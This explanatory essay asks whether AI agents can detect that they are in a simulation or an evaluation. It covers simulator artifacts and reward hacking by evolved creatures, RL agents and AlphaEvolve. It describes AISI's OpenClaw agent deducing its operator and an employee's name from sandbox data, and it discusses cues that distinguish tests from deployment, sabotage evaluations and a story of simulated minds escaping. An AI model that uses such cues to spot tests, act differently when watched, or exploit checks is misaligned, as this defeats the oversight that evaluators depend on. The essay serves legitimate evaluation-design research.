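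The method works only if the programmers chose a poor stepping rule. If they use the new velocity to update the position, as in the falling-object example earlier, the growth disappears. *Computation in Classical Mechanics* (2007) calls this the Euler-Cromer algorithm and shows that the energy only oscillates around the correct value. The rule exactly conserves a slightly altered energy, which physicists call a shadow Hamiltonian, according to *High precision applications of lattice gauge theories* (2017).

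With the same spring and time step, the energy would rise and fall by about 0.5% twice per swing. An agent could still estimate Δt from this, but the effect doesn't build up, so the agent would need precise measurements. It would also need the program to report velocities, because the positions alone lie on a perfect sine curve whose frequency is slightly wrong, and an agent that didn't know the correct frequency couldn't detect the error.

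Friction complicates the measurement too. If a spring loses 10% of its amplitude per swing to friction and gains 3.2% from Euler's rule, the agent sees a loss of about 7% and could easily attribute it to weaker friction.

### Law of nature or artifact?

An agent that has known no other world has no reason to consider a spring's growing swings an error. It may conclude, correctly for its world, that springs gain energy as they bounce.

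As *Rod Flow* (2026) explains, numerical analysts using backward error analysis treat the computed steps as an exact solution of a slightly different problem and look for the continuous law that those steps obey. For Euler's rule, this law is approximately the ordinary spring law plus a small push in the direction of motion, proportional to ω²Δt. An agent that discovered this law would predict every swing correctly. Similarly, *Error analysis based on inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (Zhu, Wu and Tang, 2022) showed that when a neural network learns laws of motion from data using a training method that itself works in time steps, it learns a modified law that absorbs the stepping error.

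Experiments can still rule out some natural explanations. If the springs gained energy from a reverse friction that was equally strong for all of them, every spring's amplitude would grow at the same rate. Under Euler's rule, the amplitude grows four times as fast for a spring that bounces twice as fast. But the agent could then propose a law of nature in which the push depends on ω², and no further test on springs would refute it.

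The agent would need to look at other events. With a time step (Δt) of 0.01 seconds, a very small ball could start to skip through a 5 cm wall at about 5 metres per second, and falling objects might deviate from a smooth curve by an amount that also depends on Δt. If the agent calculates the same Δt from springs, walls and falls, a single time step explains three oddities that would otherwise need three separate laws. That would be good evidence that time in this world advances in steps, but not proof that anyone programmed them, because discrete time could be a basic law of a universe.

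A language model has an advantage because it has read about ordinary physics and can notice when its surroundings depart from it. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models do this. The models explored 15 rooms built in the MuJoCo physics engine. One room had ordinary physics, and each of the others had one altered law. In one, for example, an object four times as heavy fell with half the acceleration. The models had up to 100 turns to throw things, wait, and build instruments, but nobody told them to look for altered laws. Another language model judged whether their reports identified the law and supported it with evidence.

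OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the 12 models to succeed, doing so in 16.7% of its runs. Its evidence supported its claims in 97.6% of runs, but it usually found only part of the law. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in just under 17% of its runs but never properly supported its whole report. Some models saw the crucial event and ignored it. For example, when a stationary ball in one room began to move by itself, Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with the experiment it had already planned.

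Astra's success rate rose to 28.6% when its instructions said that laws might be altered and included a clue. Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. Its success rate fell to 4.8% when it couldn't build instruments.

False alarms were also common. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports because they claimed an altered law or explained normal behaviour without adequate evidence. One model concluded that a grey floor tile was slippery because a ball rolled further on it after an equal push, but the ball had already been moving before each push. An agent that reasons this way could find apparent evidence of a simulator even in the real world.

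These were deliberate changes, so the test doesn't directly measure whether models can detect numerical errors, which are often much smaller. One of the rooms does illustrate how difficult the distinction is. In it, red spheres attract each other with a force

F = 20 d ÷ max(r, 0.5)³

where r is the distance between them and d points from one to the other. Beyond half a unit this is an inverse-square law, like gravity. Closer in, the force shrinks steadily to zero, because a programmer wanted to stop it from becoming enormous. The researchers told the judge to treat such numerical guards separately from the law itself. But gravity also shrinks steadily towards the centre of a solid ball of uniform density, so an agent that measured the force at all distances could reasonably conclude that each sphere's attraction came from such a ball.

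### Evidence that would favour a program

Some flaws would be harder to mistake for nature, but each has at least one rival explanation:

| What the agent finds | How a program could cause it | What a rival explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Motion depends on its angle to three perpendicular axes, everywhere | A cubic grid | A crystal has such axes only inside the material, and a background field usually picks out one direction |
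| Positions become coarser each time a coordinate doubles | Binary floating-point numbers | A faulty instrument gives the same errors when the agent carries it elsewhere |
| Objects break the usual laws when the agent looks away | Detail computed only where needed | If light from the agent's lamp affects the objects, turning off the lamp matters and turning away doesn't |
| Springs, falls and collisions all give the same time step | One stepping rule for all the physics | A natural law of discrete time predicts the same result |

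The evidence for binary numbers could be very strong. Suppose the agent finds four distances at which positions suddenly become coarser, and each is a power of two times the first, to within 1%. If the distances were scattered at random on a logarithmic scale, each of the last three would have about a 3% chance of such a match, and all three would match about once in 42,000 cases. The agent doesn't need to know the programmers' unit of length, since only the ratios matter. This is strong evidence against random thresholds, but weaker evidence against a natural process of repeated doubling, such as cell division.

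Computing detail on demand is harder to detect. The agent might leave a candle burning behind a wall and check later how far it has burned down, but the program could calculate the candle's height when the agent returns and get the same result as if it had simulated every minute. The agent can detect the shortcut only if the programmers implemented it badly.

The most helpful test is one where rival explanations predict different results. In one of the altered rooms, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. Either the balls exchanged colours or each one switched to the other colour. Astra threw two red balls together, which would both turn blue if each ball switched and stay red if they exchanged. They stayed red. An agent that suspected a grid could similarly rotate its whole apparatus by 45 degrees and repeat the measurement. An effect caused by a crystal in the apparatus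 would rotate with it, while one caused by a grid in the program would keep its original direction.

### A cubic grid for the universe

Physicists have applied this reasoning to the real world. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) examines what people would observe if the universe were a computation on a cubic grid. The idea is based on lattice quantum chromodynamics, a method for calculating the strong nuclear force that replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. Current calculations cover volumes a few femtometres across. A femtometre (fm) is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton.

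On such a grid, a particle's energy depends on its direction as well as its momentum. Let b be the distance between grid points. In units where momentum is an inverse length, the paper's formula gives a massless particle with momentum 1/b about 2.7% more energy when moving along the diagonal of a cube than along an edge. At a tenth of that momentum, the difference is about 0.03%. Directional effects would therefore be easiest to find in cosmic rays, the most energetic particles available.

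The grid also limits how much energy a particle can have, to roughly 1/b. The number of cosmic rays falls off steeply near a certain energy, and physicists already have an explanation for this, which is that the fastest ones lose energy when they collide with photons left over from the early universe. Because rays do arrive with energies up to about that point, the grid must be fine enough to carry them. This gives the bound

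b ≲ 10⁻¹² fm, or b⁻¹ ≳ 10¹¹ GeV

so the grid points could be at most about a trillionth of a proton's width apart. If the spacing were close to this limit, the grid itself might cause the fall-off, and the arrival directions of the most energetic rays would show the symmetry of a cube. If it were much smaller, the collisions would remove the rays before the grid had a visible effect. Equal numbers of rays from every direction would therefore only show that any grid must be finer.

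Beane and colleagues also considered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, whose measured magnetism differed from the theoretical value at the time. If a grid caused the difference, b⁻¹ would be about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV, which the bound from cosmic rays rules out. Unknown particles could also cause such a difference, so the team considered a cubic pattern in the sky much more specific evidence. Even that would not be conclusive, because a background field with a preferred direction can also make physics depend on direction.

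The proposal's main weakness is how much it assumes about the simulators. It requires them to use a classical computer, a rigid cubic grid and the unimproved Wilson action, the least computationally demanding version of a method humans used in 2012. Beane and colleagues admit that physicists can already reduce the grid's effects quite easily, so probably only the earliest simulations would lack such improvements. They also expect future simulators to use meshes that adapt to what is happening, which would not leave a simple cubic pattern. Nobody yet knows how to put gravity or the weak nuclear force on this kind of grid.

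"Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation" concludes that the simulated could in principle always discover the simulators, because finite resources imply a finite grid spacing. But a finite spacing can still be too small for anyone to detect. The paper's bound on the spacing is useful for one type of program, but it is very little help in judging whether the universe is a simulation. Even a clear cubic pattern would reveal only the grid spacing relative to a proton, not the computer's speed or location.

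### Learning systems that exploited the flaws

Simulated creatures have exploited errors in simulated physics for decades, apparently without understanding them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples. In these examples, a program evolves a population by making random changes, scoring the results and breeding from the best.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved block-shaped creatures to swim in a simulator that used Euler's rule. Some gained "free energy" by rapidly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Fast twitching probably worked well because, as in the spring calculation, doubling the frequency quadruples the rate of growth. Other creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air.

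Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, to save computation. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the engine pushed them out so hard that the robots vibrated across the ground. In Robert Feldt's simulation of an aircraft brake, evolution found solutions that applied forces so large that the value overflowed to zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

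OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are a better-known case from reinforcement learning, in which a network gradually changes to earn more reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a MuJoCo world with ramps and boxes. After 380 million games, seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it over to the hiders' shelter, because agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box in place. Hiders also learned to push ramps through the outer wall by exploiting the contact physics, according to the researchers' blog post, which is quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

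Box surfing appeared after about 91 billion steps of experience, at 240 steps per game. The agents saw positions, velocities and distances, and earned reward for hiding or finding. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they had a concept of a physics engine, or that they treated a box that slides along with its rider as any less normal than a box that falls.

Dharna and colleagues give an example of a hand-written exception from the game StarCraft II. The learning agents found that if they left the area where they had control, the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, took over and won battles for them. In another case, the simulator was a neural network trained to imitate the video game Doom. An agent trained inside it learned to move so that monsters' fireballs faded before they formed, which does not work in the real game. Dharna and colleagues describe the blind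 spots of such a model as new laws of physics for the agent, which is another instance of the identification problem.

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) provides a newer example. A language model wrote and revised programs that generate solar panel designs, and an optics simulator scored the designs. The first to score very well, at about four times the efficiency of a flat panel, had panels that floated in mid-air. After the researchers added a check that every panel connected to the ground, the search produced stacks of slivers less than a millimetre apart. The simulator's floating-point test failed to detect that the slivers blocked the light, so several layers could collect the same rays. After the researchers fixed this too, the best design with the same panel area as a human-designed open cube beat the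 cube by only 2.9%.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports similar cheating by AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs. Some conditions had to hold everywhere, but the checking program tested them only at separate points, and the system sometimes exploited the gaps between those points.

The solar panel search doesn't show that the language model inferred the existence of a simulator either. Its instructions already said that an evaluator would score the designs, and the search kept whatever scored well. The same applies to the Go1 policy. If an error in the simulated contact between foot and floor allowed a faster walk, training would favour that walk, and the researcher might discover the error only when the real robot stumbled.

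A correct prediction about something the agent had never tried would be stronger evidence of inference. Suppose an agent passed through a thin wall by running at it. If it had worked out that the program checks for collisions only once per step, it could predict that a wall twice as thick would require about twice the speed, and that a fast enough ball would also pass through. An agent that had only learned a rewarded movement would have to discover each of these by trial and error.

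## Real-world information left in the environment and in training data

An agent usually learns facts about people, companies and dates from information left in its files or from its training data. It could work out every flaw in its simulated physics and still know almost nothing about the people who wrote the program.

### What OpenClaw found in its sandbox

AISI published its experiment with the coding agent OpenClaw on 20 April 2026. The agent's sandbox contained ordinary administrative data with real names, so it didn't need rounding tests or a clock. The first two columns below give AISI's account of what the agent read and what it concluded. The third adds the background knowledge that each conclusion seems to require.

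| What the agent read | What it worked out | What it had to know already |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names in network settings and security certificates | Which organisation was running it | What AISI is and what it does |
| Hardware identifiers and system version strings | The cloud provider and the specific hardware | Which companies use such identifiers |
| A username in the network settings | An employee's full name | How offices turn names into usernames |
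| Its own configuration files | How the platform routes and authorises requests to language models | How such systems usually work |
| A list of over a thousand fine-tuned models | An accurate chronology of research themes | What AI safety researchers study |

Engineers had put all of this there for other reasons. Network settings get messages to the right machine, and researchers give their models descriptive names so colleagues can find them. Someone preparing a sandbox can easily overlook such data because they don't look like information about the institute.

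In one round of hardening, staff added a relay that hid the institute's own web addresses and gave the agent dummy credentials. The agent recovered the institute's name from a different source. Hardening is difficult because one fact can appear in many places and the agent needs only one of them. Suppose a sandbox contains ten separate traces of an organisation's name, and staff have a 90% chance of removing each. The chance that at least one remains is

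1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. Staff who find one trace will probably look for others like it, so the real odds may be better than this, but the calculation gives an idea of how thorough they have to be.

AISI describes what only one instance of the agent found, so its account can't be used to estimate a success rate. That agent had been instructed to search, and its training data already included information about the institute. A model trained without that information could have copied the letters "AISI" from a domain name but would have had to guess what the organisation does.

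These discoveries were a practical concern for AISI because many of its tests need the agent to use websites, code repositories and other services that the institute doesn't control. An agent that has learned an employee's name could include it in a request to one of these services, either on its own initiative or because text on a web page told it to.

### An empty environment is also a clue

AISI warns that removing nearly everything from an environment may not help, because an empty environment can itself be a sign of a test. A computer used for real work collects half-finished documents, old error messages and forgotten files.

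Suppose, for illustration, that an agent finds a bare machine in 60% of tests and 3% of real deployments. Finding one would then multiply the odds of a test by 20, so an agent that began with even odds would be about 95% sure it was in a test. An agent can make this inference only if it has some idea of what tests and real deployments look like. The Go1 policy, which walks on a featureless virtual floor, has no such knowledge and can conclude nothing from how bare its surroundings are.

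Designers can also fill the environment with convincing material. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude, the role of a research assistant inside a leading AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. When shown realistic transcripts, the models did little better than chance at distinguishing tests from real use. However, a model reading a transcript can't look for more evidence the way OpenClaw did.

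Realism also makes it harder to limit what the agent knows. A convincing imitation of an AI company has to contain plausible colleagues, projects and software, which roughly match those of real AI companies. The agent may therefore learn a good deal about the people testing it, even if it doesn't notice that it is in a test.

### What a version string means, and to whom

*LivePI* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, describes another installation of OpenClaw, on a computer rented from Amazon. The computer runs the Ubuntu 24.04.4 LTS operating system, with kernel (the core of the system) version 6.17.0-1007-aws, and OpenClaw version 2026.3.24.

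A language model that has read about computers can use these three strings to infer where it is running and roughly when. "aws" stands for Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider. Ubuntu numbers its releases by year and month, so 24.04 came out in April 2024, and the final 4 in the string indicates later updates. OpenClaw's version number looks like a date, 24 March 2026. If it is one, the agent can infer without a clock that it is probably running on or after that day.

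An agent trained only inside a simulated world would see text such as "aws" as marks without meaning. It might notice that the marks never change, or that the same letters appear in two files. But it could study them indefinitely without learning that they refer to an American company, because that link is a human convention and can't be derived from the string alone. An agent can learn the convention by training on human text.

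A model can learn something even from a kernel version string it has never seen. If the newest kernel in its training data were 6.11 and it saw 6.17, it could infer that several versions had come out since and that its knowledge was out of date. It is harder for the model to judge how far out of date. Research cited in *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the point where a model's knowledge effectively ends often differs from the cut-off date its developer reports.

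Publications about testing add to this background knowledge. By late October 2026, AISI's blog had posts on sabotage tests, sandbox escapes, detecting models that deliberately underperform, and the OpenClaw experiment. These posts may well be in later models' training data. Training on them would give a model information about which organisation runs such tests and which kinds of data had revealed that organisation's involvement in the past.

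### Pictures, sounds, place names and rewards

Human text gives an agent the most information about the outside world, but simulations also contain real-world material that nobody intended as a description. Programmers often cover simulated walls with photographs of real ones, which show the size of real bricks and how they weather. A simulated town may have streets copied from a map, signs in a particular language and cars that drive on the left. Recordings can contain a faint hum from the electricity supply, whose frequency is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America.

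A language model that can process images and sound could combine such details much as it combines version strings. For example, traffic on the right, signs in Portuguese and a 60-hertz hum would together suggest Brazil. An agent without background knowledge could still learn regularities from the same material, but it is harder to say what it could infer from a handful of images.

Reward rules reveal what the designers want. A rule that subtracts points for violent motor commands suggests that the machine can wear out or overheat. A driving simulator that subtracts far more points for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a lamp post reflects the greater value people place on human life than on property. The scores affect the Go1 policy only through training, and it has no access to the rule or the reasons behind it. A coding agent might find the scoring program among its files and read the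 programmer's comments.

Much of this information can't be removed without defeating the purpose of the simulation. The Go1's virtual body has the real robot's proportions and weights because the controller has to work on the real robot. For the same reason, designers of self-driving car simulators want simulated pedestrians to behave like real ones. But they can remove logos, street names and signatures from the files, because an agent can usually learn the task as well without them.

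### Can an agent rebuild a fact that someone removed?

Deleting a fact does little to hide it if the remaining data imply it. For example, if a report gives a total of 100 deaths and lists them by region, a reader can work out a deleted row from the others. If those add up to 83, the missing number is 17. Training data allow many inferences of this kind, though most are less exact.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a language model could recover information that was censored from its training data but still implied by other documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by an arbitrary label. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

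The distances are enough to identify the unknown city because each one places it on a circle around a known city. If it is 344 km from London and 1,053 km from Madrid, the two circles cross only at Paris and at a point in the western English Channel, where there are no cities. The model gave its answer without writing out any reasoning and without the distances in its prompt, having been trained on them one at a time.

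Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses facts from training that are absent from its current prompt, or context. In the four other tasks, fine-tuned models could also state things that no single training example contained. For example, a model trained on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even where the models failed with the same kind of examples in the prompt. The results were unreliable for smaller models and complicated patterns, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Both are now far behind the best models, so the experiment probably understates what current models could do.

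The model had already read about Paris, London and Madrid thousands of times, and the researchers had hidden only which city a label stood for. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) supports this reading. It found that in many such experiments, fine-tuning in effect adds one constant push inside the network, towards a general concept that the model already has. If this happened with the distances, the training pushed the model towards its existing concept of Paris, and could not have worked this way for a city that the model had no concept of.

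An agent trying to identify its operators is often in the same position as the model with the distances. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on the names and described habits of invented chatbots, without any examples of their conversations. GPT-4o could then infer the name of at least one chatbot from answers typical of it. Inferring a laboratory's identity from the style of its tests would be similar, and OpenClaw did something close to this when it recognised an evaluation partly from its knowledge of AISI's work. The same paper cites findings that models absorb more from sources that later training data confirms than from sources it contradicts. A designer who planted false documents to mislead an agent would therefore have to make the rest of the data agree with them.

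Even a narrow set of training examples can suggest a whole historical period to a model. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it came from the 19th century in other respects too. The examples mentioned no dates, but a model trained on a wide range of text associates old bird names with other things from their time. The experiment measured only behaviour, and a model may behave this way without believing that it is in the 19th century.

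An agent can't reconstruct some facts, however clever it is. It can work out a coin's bias from enough flips and a city's position from enough distances, but it can learn an employee's name only from some record of it. If staff had removed every trace of the name, the agent could have inferred that someone who worked on AI safety and probably spoke English operated the sandbox, but it could only have guessed the surname. Arbitrary facts such as names, passwords and addresses are therefore the easiest to protect by deletion, if the deletion is complete. General facts, such as how infections spread, are the hardest to protect this way because so many other facts depend on them.

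### Filtering a topic out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested deletion on a large scale as a way to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. They filtered the training text with a quick search for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to examine the flagged documents. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch and tested them with questions that stand in for the dangerous knowledge.

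Filtering the training data greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Existing methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it, failed after less than a tenth as much training.

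This is some evidence that models can't easily reconstruct a topic filtered out of their training data. The filtered models were trained on a great deal of other text, but they didn't infer enough from it to do well on the tests. However, they were small by current standards, and *Connecting the Dots* found that the stronger of two models was better at combining scattered evidence. A much larger model trained without the same material might therefore infer more about the missing topic.

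Filtering the training data also doesn't remove information from the environment. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use the dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. One textbook forgotten among a simulated agent's files could therefore undo much of the filtering's effect, because the agent could read the relevant page without needing 300 million tokens of retraining.

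How long filtering keeps knowledge out of a model may depend on the type of model. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering in open-weight protein models, which learn from biological data instead of ordinary prose, was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. The models and data were too different for this finding to contradict O'Brien and colleagues' result, but it makes applying their figure of 10,000 steps to other systems risky.

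Filtering out most copies of a text can also reduce memorisation by less than the percentage of copies removed. *Reading or Remembering?* cites research showing that memorisation grows log-linearly with the number of copies, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount. If a passage appears 1,000 times and a filter removes 99% of the copies, ten remain. Going from one copy to 1,000 takes three tenfold increases, and the filter reverses two of them, so it removes only about two thirds of the memorisation added by the extra copies. Memorisation also increases with model size, so a filter that is adequate for a small model may leave too many copies for a large one.

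### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

Another way to withhold knowledge is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Economists want such models because an ordinary model's forecast of the 2015 markets may draw on text written afterwards. Historians hope to use them to study how people of a period wrote and thought. Both groups need to know whether a model contains information from after the cutoff date, so they have looked carefully for leaks.

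*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, surveys earlier models with training cut-offs in the past. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small English models with cut-offs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has a model for every year from 1999 to 2024. The largest historical models in the survey are Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and versions with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913.

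Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows about later events is cheaper, but it doesn't work well. *Reading or Remembering?* reports that models recall economic figures from their training data even when told to use only information from before an earlier cutoff date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting the best models to write as people of the past produces convincing results. Fine-tuning a commercial model on about 200 passages from the period, for $29.50, brought its style much closer to that of the originals. But the model had also been trained on later text, so later knowledge could still appear in its output.

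The same paper describes GPT-1914, a small model trained from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914, as the only one of its methods guaranteed to be free of anachronism. That guarantee depends on the accuracy of the dates in the library catalogue. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a test on historical events revealed later knowledge in its model, despite extensive filtering of both the historical text and the data for subsequent training. The developers traced one leak to journals and other serials, where their largest source gave a single main date for a whole series. A volume from 1935 could be mistaken for pre-1913 text if the series had begun in 1880.

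The developers say the leakage is difficult to eliminate completely, and even a tiny rate matters at this scale. If, for illustration, one token in 10,000 of a 54-billion-token collection came from misdated volumes, the model would have been trained on 5.4 million tokens written after its cutoff date, or roughly 40 novels' worth. That would be enough text to mention a world war, antibiotics and perhaps a computer.

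A historical model might know a later fact and still fail a question about it because the wording is unfamiliar, so a low test score doesn't prove ignorance. To find out why historical models do badly on a modern benchmark, the developers made one version of it without later topics and another in older language, and found that style strongly affected the results. They also worry that a model may have absorbed social values from after 1913. These are hard to detect because testers have to draw out the model's opinions and judge which century they belong to.

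*Reading or Remembering?* describes a test in which a group of economists gave models only a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date, and allowed them to answer "unknown". With no news to reason from, any other answer had to come from memory or guesswork. The probability of such an answer fell sharply for dates after the training data ended. A similar test could show whether an agent had learned a withheld fact in training or inferred it from its surroundings. Testers would ask the same question without those surroundings and check whether the agent still gave the same answer.

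Information about the future can also leak through the environment. *FutureSim* (2026) replays real news to agents that predict what happens next. Its sandbox shows them only articles published up to the current simulated day, limits the search tool to the same date and blocks the live web. The agents also can't see the environment's program and data, or files from other runs. These precautions don't affect what a model remembers from training, so the test can be fair only if the events happened after the model's knowledge cutoff.

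A leak-free historical model would allow a much better experiment on reconstruction than one based on distances to Paris. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions the proposed "Einstein test", in which a model given only the physics of the time has to arrive at a later discovery. Success would show that an agent can work out an important general fact that it was never given. With misdated journals in the training data, though, nobody could be sure that the model hadn't learned the answer from them.

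### Keeping out a topic and keeping out the world

A classifier can filter out a topic such as viruses because documents about it share words that other documents lack. But a filter for evidence of an outside world would have to reject every human document, because they all contain some. Even a soup recipe implies people who get hungry, a planet where onions grow, and someone who wrote the recipe down.

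Cutting off training data at a certain date removes much more than filtering out a topic, but it too leaves enough for a model to suspect that its world is false. Text written up to 1913 contains nothing about graphics processors, cloud companies or AI safety, so a model trained only on that text couldn't hypothesize that it was running on an A100. The text would still contain a great deal about human beings, as well as the idea that a whole world might be false. In 1641, Descartes imagined a demon who deceived him about everything he perceived, and a model trained on his work could apply that idea to itself.

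The two methods therefore withhold different information. O'Brien and colleagues' filter could make a model much less useful to someone planning a biological attack, but the model would still be trained on text about the companies and people who build AI. A historical model would lack those facts but might have information on the chemistry of explosives, which was well advanced by 1913. To withhold information about the outside world, designers would need agents that had never been trained on human text, in worlds built for them from the start.

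A model whose training data had been perfectly filtered to exclude everything after 1913 could not interpret the hardware identifiers or the letters "aws" in OpenClaw's sandbox. It might still recognise an English surname in the employee's username and conclude that a person had been there.

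## How much a small amount of real data can reveal

An English surname is only a few letters long, and the historical model could learn from it only because it had read about English people. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a powerful enough reasoner would need far less background and data than most people assume.

### A message from the simulators

The story takes place on an Earth with many more geniuses than ours. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star every 1.005 seconds. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each change conveys one bit. After about five hours the pattern almost repeats, starting at the 16,385th bit. Scientists infer that the message is a grid with 512 cells per row and 32 bits per cell. Neighbouring cells are similar, as in a picture, but cells in the same row are more alike than cells in the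 same column, so it can't be an ordinary picture.

The grid ends after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, which take about a month and a half to arrive. After years of analysis, two theories remain. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To avoid theories that merely fit data already seen, the scientists show talented students only the first 32 rows and test how well their models predict the other 224.

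Ten years later, a second grid rules out the automaton theory and shows how the objects move. A third grid shows how they accelerate. By the fifth, the physicists can predict almost exactly what will arrive. Over the following millennia, people conclude that they live in a simulation, work out the simulators' psychology and eventually escape.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his observations. He claims that if a Bayesian superintelligence, one that updates its probabilities perfectly, watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", though perhaps not the dominant one. He adds that the superintelligence might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

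Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what data can reveal. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. A 2024 animated version by Arthur Frost, which Yudkowsky reviewed, simplifies the first limit to a rule that each bit can "at most halve your uncertainty". That is true only on average. If 999 of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses predict a 0 and a 1 arrives, that one bit eliminates all 999.

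### Which theories fit a falling apple?

A computational physicist who writes as titotal objected to the webcam claim in April 2023. He took it to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. He acknowledged that other readings were possible.

He granted that the first few frames are very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge, some marks disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other. A reasoner could infer a solid, three-dimensional object from this. A third frame lets the reasoner detect acceleration. After that, each frame adds less, and the 21st adds almost nothing to the first 20. More pixels don't help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records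 no more than a toy camera.

The frames also contain no sign that masses attract each other, because the attraction between two apples is too weak to see. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, apparently because he did not divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. Footage of two apples falling side by side without visibly moving towards each other would therefore seem to be evidence against Newton's law of gravitation. To measure the attraction between masses, Henry Cavendish needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind.

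titotal listed simpler explanations for the fall. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might just accelerate when nothing stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Even if a reasoner guessed that masses attract, it could not tell whether the force falls with the square of the distance or with the cube.

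A calculation shows how far out of reach that distinction is. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 cm by the third. If gravity follows the inverse-square law, it gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the centre of the Earth, and the apple falls further than it would under constant acceleration by

(0.022 m)² ÷ (3 × 6,370,000 m) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ m

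or about a quarter of the width of a hydrogen atom. One pixel of a webcam picture might cover half a millimetre. General relativity changes the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface by less than one part in a billion, and a slightly heavier Earth would have the same effect on the apple. The classic tests of the theory used the orbit of Mercury and starlight that passed close to the Sun.

### Considering a theory and believing it

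Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, not that it would believe it. They read the passage correctly, and this claim is much easier to defend. Mathematicians had developed curved geometry before Einstein needed it, so a reasoner that had explored enough mathematics could have the theory ready before it saw an apple. One of titotal's rival explanations leads towards general relativity, because Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from the acceleration of a spaceship.

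But the defence makes the claim less impressive. The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis from the start and gives shorter ones a higher probability. It would already be considering general relativity, along with countless false theories, before it saw the first frame. The important quantity is the probability it gives general relativity, which can be expressed in bits.

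Each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its initial probability. The hypothesis then gains or loses according to how well it predicted the data. Its total cost is

bits to state the hypothesis + log₂(1 ÷ the probability it gave the data)

and the hypothesis with the lowest total cost is the most probable. A very short hypothesis, that every bit is a coin flip, gives any particular message of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so it costs about n bits in total. No theory can do better on the data than to predict it with certainty, at a cost of zero. The data can therefore favour a theory over coin flips by at most n bits. A theory that takes k more bits to state can't win unless it saves more than k bits in describing the data, and with fewer than k bits of data it can't win at all. (A theory can lose to another by more than n bits if it ruled out something that happened, but then it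 also loses to coin flips.)

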